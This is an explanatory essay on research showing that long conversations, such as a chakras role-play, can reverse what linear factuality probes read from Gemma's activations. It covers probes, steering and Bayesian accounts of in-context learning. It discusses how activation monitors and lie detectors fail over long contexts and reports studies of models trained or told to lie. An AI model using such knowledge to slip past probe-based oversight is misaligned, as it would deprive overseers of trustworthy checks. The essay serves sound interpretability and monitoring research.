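# Why conversations shift what language models represent as factual: inference about the speaker or corrupted world knowledge

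## The question and the tools needed to ask it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, turn text into long lists of numbers as they process it. Some of those numbers carry information about whether a statement is true, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract it. Probes often work well on short factual questions. Over a conversation, however, their classifications on some questions can reverse, so that right answers score as non-factual and wrong answers as factual.

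Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can reverse which answers Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, represents as factual. They asked it yes/no questions about chakras, the energy centres that some Indian spiritual traditions locate in the body. When a question whose correct answer is "No" is asked on its own, the model typically represents "No" as factual. When the same question follows a role-play in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god, it represents "Yes" as factual. The accuracy of the model's own answers to the chakra questions also falls, from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on general factual questions falls only from 99% to 95%, so general confusion is a poor explanation.

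One explanation is that the model has inferred who is speaking. The transcript (the text before the question) sounds like a believer, so the next words should fit a believer, and the model now represents what that speaker considers true. Its own estimate of the world could be intact, much as a novelist can write an astrologer's dialogue without believing in astrology. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a reading of this kind. The rival explanation is that the model's estimate of the world has itself shifted, and by more than a few pages of talk about chakras could justify. Both could be partly right.

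Alternatively, the probe may no longer measure what it originally did. Its designers fitted it to short, isolated questions, and what it picked up there may correlate with truth in that setting but not in a long role-play. The reversal would then be a fact about the probe and little evidence of what the model represents as true.

The answer matters because monitors and lie detectors that read a model's activations, its internal numbers, rely on "factual" keeping the same meaning throughout a conversation. Google already uses monitors of this kind, called probes, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind that deployment and reports that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. If a model has only taken on a speaker's point of view, a better probe might still recover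 its estimate of what is true, but if the conversation has changed that estimate, there may be no correct one left to recover in that context.

### Predicting the next token

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Training adjusts it so that the token that did follow gets more probability. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole text. For three tokens,

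p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given", and longer texts just add factors.

This objective has no term for truth. People who disagree with one another wrote the training text. If a forum post opens with three paragraphs in praise of crystal healing, a good predictor of the fourth should put more weight on what the author seems to think than on what a physician would say. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chat models, traces a model's ability to play different characters to its training in predicting what each of them might say. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), post-training draws out and refines one character in particular, the helpful Assistant that users meet. The model can still continue text in other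 voices.

A language model processes a chat as a single sequence of text, with markers separating the user's messages from the model's replies, and predicts the next token of the Assistant's turn. Its computation on a given sequence of tokens is the same whoever wrote them, so the chakras experiment could use a script. The researchers pasted in a conversation that Gemma had not written, with the Assistant's turns formatted as though it had.

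### Weights, context and activations

Training produces the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, but the context changes. The context is all the text that the model processes before it predicts the next token. A model can learn a new task from examples in its context alone, which researchers call in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the weights as holding a general procedure and the activations as holding the information that the model has extracted from the current prompt.

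So the chakras conversation affected Gemma only through its activations. In a fresh chat, the same question will produce the same representation of "No" as before, because the weights haven't changed. If the conversation corrupted the model's knowledge, it did so only within that context, without erasing the stored facts.

The change need not be shallow. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a standard building block of these models, processing a question with context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly different weights. This is a way of describing the computation, and the stored weights don't change. But while a transcript is in context, it can affect the model somewhat like a small amount of retraining would.

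A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, a vector h with some thousands of entries. Each layer updates these vectors and passes them on, and the top layer's output yields the prediction. The representation passed from layer to layer is usually called the residual stream (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). Computation at one token can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, so a remark made forty lines earlier can affect how the model processes a question.

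A researcher therefore has to choose which token and layer to examine. Lampinen and colleagues appended each question to the context, supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the vector at the answer token in every layer. This let them compare how the model represents the two answers, even when it would never have produced one of them on its own. In Gemma, factuality becomes readable roughly a third of the way through the layers.

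### Training a probe for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set out the method in a form that later work still largely follows. They took simple statements that are clearly true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means in English, and labelled each one. They ran each statement through a model and saved the activation vector x at the end of the sentence, at one chosen layer. This made each statement a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they looked for a direction that separates the true points from the false ones.

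There are two common ways to find this direction. Logistic regression searches for a vector θ such that σ(θ·x) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The product θ·x measures how far the point x lies along θ, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps that number into the range from 0 to 1. The simpler method needs no search. It subtracts the average of the false points from the average of the true points. Both methods produce a linear probe, and the line along which the probe separates factual from non-factual answers is the factuality direction.

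Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 80% of a set of statements and kept the rest for testing. They also ran a more demanding test of whether the probes transferred to other subjects. Probes trained only on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models they tested. The basic procedure has changed little since. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also fits logistic regression to activations from the final token at one layer, with a 70/30 split between training and testing.

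Such a probe might detect likely text rather than truth, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Negated statements help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", one of the models that Marks and Tegmark used gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the sentence false. When they trained probes on likely versus unlikely text with no factual content, those probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood diverge. The model must therefore encode something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

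They could not separate truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed", because the two coincide on simple, uncontroversial statements. This limit matters in the chakras case, where what the participants in the conversation believe differs from what is true.

A probe inherits this kind of ambiguity from its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then scored two replies, a correct 13 in the wrong brackets and an incorrect 11 in square brackets. On a set of such pairs, nearly every probe taken from earlier work ranked the wrong answers in the requested format above the correct answers in the wrong format. Honesty and following instructions go together in ordinary training data, and those probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model followed instructions.

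This kind of drift can also occur within a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, froze it, and tracked its score after the user replied. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose both on answers that stayed wrong and on answers that switched to the correct one, so it tracked the answer the model settled on more than the truth. The pattern did not replicate on new questions for most of the other models tested. Still, one clear case is enough reason to consider that a probe may have failed.

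### Steering along a direction

A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this with activation steering. While the model is running, they add a multiple of a chosen direction d to the activation vector h, and the remaining layers then process the result. The edit replaces h with h + m·d, where m sets its strength. *VIAS* (2026), which uses the technique to adjust the values that a model expresses, notes that steering leaves the weights unchanged and so takes far less compute than retraining.

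Marks and Tegmark used steering to check their truth directions. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third without a label, and pushed the activations over the third statement towards "true". On their scale, 0 means the push had no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, using directions from statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression scored 0.33. The two kinds of probe had classified the test statements about equally well.

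This should make us careful with the chakras result. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe by logistic regression and read activations after the answer, so they could not easily test whether the direction causally affects the model's answers. In a separate experiment, they steered activations before the answer, along a direction that normally biases the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering biased it towards "No".

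### Bayes' rule in odds form

Both explanations are about how far a transcript should move a model, and that calls for a standard of how far evidence ought to move anyone. Bayes' rule supplies one. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses, a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance of winning. The rule, as the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* states it, is

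posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, so a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

Suppose that 1 in 100 speakers believes in chakras, so the prior odds that a given speaker is a believer are 1 to 99. If the speaker writes a sentence that believers write 20 times as often as other people do, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A second sentence of the same strength raises them to 400 to 99, or about 80%. This calculation treats the sentences as independent evidence, but sentences in one conversation overlap, so the second usually adds less evidence than the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics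 Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this arithmetic to language models, with the context supplying the likelihood ratios and steering changing the prior odds.

The same two sentences provide almost no evidence for a different hypothesis, that chakras exist. Believers write such things whether or not chakras exist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it is 1.05 and the starting odds are again 1 to 99, the two sentences raise the probability from 1% to about 1.05%. A predictor that followed the rule would therefore change its estimate of who is speaking a lot, but barely change its estimate of whether chakras exist. The factuality probe gives a single score for each answer, and a reversed score could come from a change in either probability.

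## The conversations in which a factuality probe reverses

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind placed several transcripts in Gemma's context, including the chakras role-play. Some reversed the probe's classifications, while others barely changed its output. This variation is better evidence about what causes the reversals than any single reversal.

### The questions and the margin

The experiments use yes/no questions split equally between those answers, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 50%. A language model wrote questions on each topic and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer. The researchers filtered the results by hand.

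Some questions were generic, meaning that the researchers expected no conversation to affect the answer. These included "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and simple questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Other questions targeted the topic of one conversation. For a conversation about machine consciousness, these included "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

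The researchers trained the probe on 90% of a set of generic questions and tested it on the other 10%. The probe therefore extrapolates from other subjects when it is applied to questions about chakras.

They also chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, both in an empty context and after the transcripts under study. This gave the probe a good chance of still working after a long conversation, but it also partly explains the probe's good results on generic questions after a conversation. I don't think this matters much, because the main pattern holds across layers.

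The factuality margin summarises the probe's verdicts on a whole set of questions. For a question q with right answer a⁺ and wrong answer a⁻, let φ(q, a) be the probe's raw score for answer a, before σ is applied. Then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

with the sum running over all the questions in the set. If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it subtracts 5.

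The formula takes a difference, so a shift that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect it. This mattered after the consciousness conversation, when the probe scored both right and wrong answers as somewhat less factual, but the right answers ended up below the wrong ones. A general drift towards "Yes" also cancels out, because it raises the margin on half of the questions and lowers it on the other half. The formula doesn't show how many questions reversed, because a few large reversals can outweigh many small scores in the right direction.

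### Opposite day

The researchers began with a simple transcript. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The Assistant plays along by replying that today is not opposite day and that it will not do this. In the two examples that follow, the Assistant says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

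This test used a probe fitted only in an empty context. The probe separated right from wrong answers much less well after the announcement, and its classifications reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical versus unethical answers reversed in the same way.

The probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the situation calls for. It seems less likely that Gemma had come to believe the wrong answers. Developers train chat models to answer factually, so in an empty context the expected answer is also the true one, and a probe fitted there cannot distinguish the two.

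Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this problem in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then fitted a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe ranked nearly every pair of cases in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.006 (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply have read a copy of the bit carried over from the prompt. Even so, a score far below chance doesn't show that a model has lost the information.

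Lampinen and colleagues applied the same remedy in the rest of their experiments. They trained the probe on generic questions both in an empty context and after the opposite-day transcript, and labelled each answer by whether it was really true. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would fail on half of this training data.

This rules out one wrong interpretation but leaves others open. A speaker playing opposite day still knows the right answers, so the speaker's beliefs match the truth in both kinds of training example. The improved probe could be tracking either.

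Later evidence suggests that this kind of training helps. Von Klinski and colleagues added to a probe's training data questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Their probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.900 when three models, including Gemma 3 27B, played flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. However, each test was a single question and answer, and a long conversation may be harder.

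### The consciousness and chakras conversations

The consciousness transcript is part of a real conversation that Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers on the Gemma study, had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 6 and 7 March 2024. The full conversation has 49 turns and 43,000 words. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the religious and cultural sources of what Claude wrote. For the replay, the researchers changed the names so that the transcript referred to Gemma. Google's Gemini wrote the chakras role-play on request.

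In both conversations, the improved probe reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The factuality margin on those questions went from positive to negative, while the margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same. A probe trained without the opposite-day examples gave similar results, so training on those examples did not remove the effect.

Gemma's own answers also changed. The table shows the percentage it got right in each context. A dash means the study gives no figure for that combination.

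| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma scored zero by answering "No" wherever "Yes" was right and vice versa, so its answers still depended closely on what each question asked. If the conversation had merely confused it, or made it agreeable enough to say "Yes" to everything, it would have scored about 50% on a balanced set. This does not reveal Gemma's own estimate of the facts, since a sincere believer in chakras might give the same answers.

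The figure for identity questions fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. The researchers had classed these questions as generic, but a role-play in which the model calls itself a god is relevant to whether it is a language model. The conversation's effect extended beyond chakras to the character the model was playing.

On opposite day, a model that exactly reversed its usual answers would have scored 13.6% on the consciousness questions. Gemma scored 45.5%, close to chance, so it did not follow the instruction consistently on those questions. It scored lower in the long conversation, at 36.4%, but I would not read much into the gap. The percentages would fit a set of only 22 consciousness questions, so the gap would be two answers. The chakras figures would fit a set of 18.

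A deeper problem with the consciousness result is that nobody can be sure of the right answers. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing AI consciousness, observes that experts disagree even about what consciousness depends on. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues combined a range of theories in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) and found that the evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively.

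We can be more certain that the consciousness questions measure movement away from a default answer. Shanahan and Singler note that developers have trained some commercial models to deny being conscious. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several openly available models deny being sentient, and that probing their activations gave no evidence that the denials were untruthful. So such a model may well represent "No" as true in an empty context. If a long discussion then moves the model off that answer, it has not necessarily moved from a truth to a falsehood.

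The chakras conversation therefore deserves more weight. The researchers included it partly because they expected the right answers to be less ambiguous. It is imperfect too, since Gemma got more than a fifth of the chakras questions wrong before the conversation started.

A model might process a pasted script differently from a conversation it took part in, so the researchers also repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies. They changed the user's messages only where those replies required it. The verdicts reversed in much the same way, so at least in this conversation, the effect does not depend on Gemma reading someone else's words under its own name.

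### Changing sides, telling stories and admitting mistakes

One test used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the factuality margin began to oscillate with the side the model was playing. If a conversation persuades a model by accumulating evidence, the model's representations should not reverse each time the speaker changes.

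The probe's oscillation as the conversation changes sides is good evidence against slow persuasion. All the earlier arguments remain in the context, so a single new message is unlikely to outweigh them, and it is even less likely that each later message would do so again. The oscillation is weaker evidence that the model keeps a separate, stable estimate of the truth. Each change of side also changes the most recent argument, so a model that gave far too much weight to the latest message would oscillate too. Even a corrupted estimate would exist only in the activations, so it could change as quickly as the text does.

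A different test kept the unusual content but removed the role. In each of two conversations, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the Assistant supplies one. One story is about a civilisation that lives inside the sun, and the other is about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test. Gemini wrote both, and the researchers edited them into this format by hand.

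The story about the sun barely changed the factuality margin. The story about the conscious model changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had. Text full of false claims is evidently not enough to reverse the probe, even when the Assistant appears to have written it.

The obvious interpretation is that a storyteller doesn't claim that the story is true. Someone who writes about people living in the sun gives no sign of believing in them, whereas the Assistant in the chakras role-play makes its claims in its own voice. But the stories also differ from the conversations in subject and number of turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. A better experiment would put the same claims about chakras into a story and into a sincere conversation of equal length.

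The researchers also tried to undo the chakras reversal by adding one exchange to the end of the transcript. The user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its responses. The Assistant then criticises its earlier responses for reinforcing misleading ideas and gives examples.

This single exchange moved the margin on the chakras questions a long way back towards the right answers, but not above zero. The partial recovery is hard to interpret. The model may still have given some probability to both the believer and the critic speaking next. Or the long role-play may have shifted its estimate of the facts, and the short retraction only partly corrected it.

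The same exchange also unexpectedly lowered the margin on generic questions, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that playing a critic of its own work may make the model less confident in later answers, but they leave this as a hypothesis to test. A smaller margin is not a reliable sign that the model knows less, because the margin can fall substantially while the model's answers stay almost as accurate as before.

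### Other models, probes and layers

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals, though somewhat more weakly. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change on the questions about either conversation. The effect therefore seems to grow with capability, which would be surprising if it were only a malfunction of weak models. But the small model also handles long contexts less well, and a model that loses track of a conversation has less opportunity to be influenced by it, so the researchers caution that they cannot isolate the effect of size.

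Evidence from outside the Gemma family is thin. The opposite-day reversal also occurred in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. But Qwen answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers did not run the longer conversations on it because they had no reliable baseline for measuring a change. The opposite-day result supports the abstract's claim that the changes occur across model families, but the evidence from the longer conversations, which are the more important result, comes only from Gemma.

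They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that needs no labels marking which answers are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS takes each question with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions consistent, opposite classifications.

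Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-back generic questions correctly. These probes usually did better than chance on the consciousness and chakras questions in an empty context, but were often at or below chance after the conversations. After a long conversation, CCS also often fell below chance on generic questions that Gemma was still answering correctly, so it is unreliable here and its agreement with the main probe adds little evidence.

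The effect of steering reversed after the chakras conversation, but after the consciousness conversation the same steering worked much as it had in an empty context.

The factuality probe reversed in both conversations, but steering reversed only in the one about chakras. Someone who had tested the steering direction only on the long consciousness conversation might have wrongly concluded that it was safe for long contexts.

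How the reversal happens inside the model is still unclear. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied a simpler case that might be related. They told Llama-3.1-8B either to be honest or to lie about simple statements, and computed a separate factuality direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, but from about the ninth layer they rotated apart until they were almost opposite. The same rotation appeared when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and when they had it play roles, such as a salesperson chasing commission, without telling it to lie.

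Yang and colleagues think the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the task. They copied the activity of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of heads was enough to shift the answers towards lying and to produce the rotation. They take this to mean that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, but they don't show that the rotation produces the lie.

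Lampinen and colleagues found no layers in Gemma where the right answers in the chakras conversation still scored as factual before reversing in later layers, as one might expect if the conversation worked in the same way. The reversal was already there when factuality first became readable, around layers 24 to 26, and it persisted through the later layers. That could mean a long conversation affects the retrieval of the fact itself, leaving no intact original estimate to find. But their probe could not read factuality in the earlier layers, so it could have missed an early stage of the kind Yang and colleagues describe. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of probe, and the Llama prompts were short. Someone should run the layer-by-layer comparison on the chakras transcript.

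### The role-play interpretation and its limits

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that Gemma's representations change to fit its role in the conversation, rather than reflecting a more fundamental change in its knowledge or beliefs. They cite the oscillation in the argument and the partial recovery after self-criticism, because in both cases a change of role quickly changed the verdicts. They also cite the similarity between replayed and genuine conversations. If the representations depend on the role the text implies, it should make little difference who wrote the Assistant's lines.

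I find this plausible, and it explains the weak effect of the stories better than simple exposure to false claims does. But the experiments do not show whether the probe tracks what the character believes, what the character would say, or an estimate of the world that the role has distorted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to models in a role, also cautions that such probes may pick up coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

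The researchers acknowledge that they tested few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions, and that they examined only a narrow range of concepts. They also had no way to rule out that asking a question changes the role. A blunt factual question after pages of mysticism could suggest that a different kind of speaker is about to answer, in which case asking it would change what the researchers were trying to measure.

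When the activations are read at the answer token, the probe's score may also partly reflect how well the answer suits the character whose influence is in question, because the model has already processed a "Yes" or "No" attributed to that character. Reading the activations before the answer would give a score that is easier to interpret, if the question were explicitly about the world rather than the speaker's views.

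## In-context learning as inference about a hidden cause

Bayes' rule sets a standard for how much a transcript should change a predictor's probabilities. Most of the evidence on whether language models come near that standard comes from studies of in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model learns from examples in its context by inferring what kind of text it is reading. On that view, a model that reads pages of talk about chakras and then continues as a believer would is making the same kind of inference it makes with any text.

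### Why a good predictor infers a concept

Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model, puts the most probability on "Polish". It wasn't trained specifically to complete lists like this, but its training text contained many biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the later sentences of a biography more easily if it has inferred from the earlier ones that the text is a biography, and it can use the same skill to complete the list.

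The theory treats every document as having a hidden concept c, which determines what tends to follow what. The predictor sees only the text x, so it has to average over the concepts that could have produced it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), summed over concepts c.

The first factor is the probability of a continuation y under a given concept. The second is the probability of that concept given the text, which Bayes' rule supplies: it is proportional to p(x | c) p(c). (In the full version the first factor depends on the text as well, since "Polish" suits Curie and not Gandhi.)

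Suppose there are only two concepts, lists of nationalities and lists of occupations, which start out equally likely, and "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 after Marie Curie's name in the first kind of list and 0.05 in the second. With no examples, the predictor gives "Polish" a probability of 0.475. If each example is seven times as likely in a list of nationalities as in a list of occupations, two examples raise the odds of a nationality list to 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The probability of "Polish" then rises to about 0.88, only because the predictor is more certain which kind of list it has been given, not because it has learned anything about Curie.

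With n such examples the odds are 7ⁿ to 1. More generally, n examples multiply the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one by exp(n·r), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example (here −log 7, or about −1.95). If r stays below some negative number for every wrong concept, their weights shrink towards zero as n grows, and the right concept alone determines the prediction.

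The prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a normal biography wouldn't do. This complicates the inference because the jump is improbable under every concept and might happen to be less improbable under a wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still converges on the best available answer, provided that each example's information about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump.

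The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, which no real model has. It also assumes that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple generator that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each one. Ordinary prose is much richer than that. Finally, it assumes that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training text.

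### A synthetic test

The researchers built a small dataset, GINC, in which these assumptions nearly hold. It has 1,000 training documents, with about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

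When every training document came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt did not help a transformer. They also did not help when the model was trained on random transitions, even though it had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The model therefore needed training documents that were internally consistent and different from one another, and exposure to varied text alone was not enough.

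In-context learning failed again when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training. This is an important limit on the theory, because inference of this kind selects among hypotheses the predictor already has. If none of them matches the true cause, more evidence may only increase the probability it assigns to a wrong one.

The theory does not explain some of the results. The 16-layer transformer predicted held-out text slightly better than an LSTM did, but its in-context accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 95.8% for the LSTM. A theory that considers only the training distribution does not explain this gap. Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10–40%.

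GINC shows that text with hidden concepts is enough to produce in-context learning. But the researchers designed it to fit their theory, so it is weak evidence that a model trained on the web works the same way.

### How fast the balance shifts

Bigelow and colleagues turned the idea into a formula and tested it on chat models. They consider just two hypotheses, a target concept and its absence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and their formula is

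log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples in the context, and γ sets how much evidence the examples carry. The exponent α makes later examples count for less. In the remaining term, m is the strength of the steering and a is how well it works. The function σ, the same one used in the probes earlier, converts log odds into a probability.

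This example uses the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The last column adds +1 for steering.

| Examples (N) | Log odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 1. Evidence accumulates fastest during the flat start, even though the model's answers hardly change there. The first four examples raise the log odds by 2, and it takes another twelve to raise them by 2 more.

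The crossover N* is the number of examples at which the two hypotheses are equally likely. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the example this is 4² = 16. Steering that adds 1 lowers it to 3² = 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 5² = 25. The formula treats steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount whatever the context contains. Treating it this way assumes that the model represents the concept along a single direction in its activations.

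Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, and others used Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The main datasets each contain 1,000 yes/no questions about whether a statement is something the model would say. One covers the belief that life has no meaning, and "Yes" expresses the belief in half of its questions and "No" in the other half. The researchers varied the number of answered questions in the context from 0 to 128 and measured the model's answer to a new question. In a separate test, the examples were sentences of financial news with the sentiment labels swapped, and the model had to learn the new labelling.

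Across five character datasets, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on held-out data. The correlation was 0.97 for the crossovers, 0.96 for the swapped labels, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to endorse. It was also 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter model, but that model shifted after only a few examples.

### What the fit leaves open

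These correlations are impressive, but the researchers fitted four free parameters to each dataset and then predicted the same model's behaviour on the same concept at steering strengths left out of the fitting. This shows that the formula describes the whole surface well, which is much easier than predicting how a model will respond to a concept nobody has measured.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different curve, with separate terms for the prior, the efficiency of learning and the probability of each example. On GPT-2 models, it matched the accuracy of existing scaling laws. If several curves fit about equally well, a close fit only modestly supports the reasoning behind any one of them.

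The discount α is harder to interpret. If the examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount to the log odds, and α would be zero. In the invented example, the crossover would then come at N = 4, and 36 examples would bring the log odds to 32, which is practical certainty. Real models move more slowly, but Bayes' rule alone doesn't require a discount. Bigelow and colleagues take theirs from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) and justify it by the observed rate at which models' predictions improve with more examples.

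The discount could still be reasonable, because a hundred questions about whether life has meaning largely repeat one another, or it could be a defect in how models use long contexts. The formula fits equally well in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether a model's beliefs have shifted as far as the evidence warrants, which is what would distinguish a warranted change from corruption.

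The formula also describes averages, whereas the chakras transcript is a single sequence. For each setting the researchers sampled 100 random sequences of examples, and they note that the formula fits average behaviour better than it fits the raw data. Very strong steering breaks the pattern, with answers drifting back to chance even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

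### Tests with a known right answer

Much of the argument over whether in-context learning is Bayesian has been about coin flips, because the correct posterior is easy to calculate for them, while nobody can calculate it for a conversation about chakras.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that needs only the model's outputs. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a possibly biased coin and gives heads a 70% chance on the next one. If the model generates the next 24 flips itself and then predicts the one after those, its average prediction over many repeats should still be 70%, because the generated flips contain no information about the coin. This is the martingale property. Without it, a model's predictions shift, on average, when its own guesses are added to its input. The same failure would matter in a long chat, where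 the model's earlier replies become part of its input.

Most of the models passed when they were given 50 flips and generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

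The paper gives more weight to short runs because a few lapses in a long run could make even a mostly Bayesian predictor fail the test. A model with a 1% chance per step of wandering off the task has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Such lapses are a less convincing explanation for the failures on numbers drawn from a bell curve.

A Bayesian predictor must have the martingale property only if it treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A predictor that allowed for a trend in the coin's bias would fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. The documents in Xie's theory are not exchangeable, and neither are conversations, because a claim followed by a retraction differs from a retraction followed by the same claim. The test is therefore strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference on coin flips, but much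 weaker evidence against the idea that models infer the hidden causes of a conversation.

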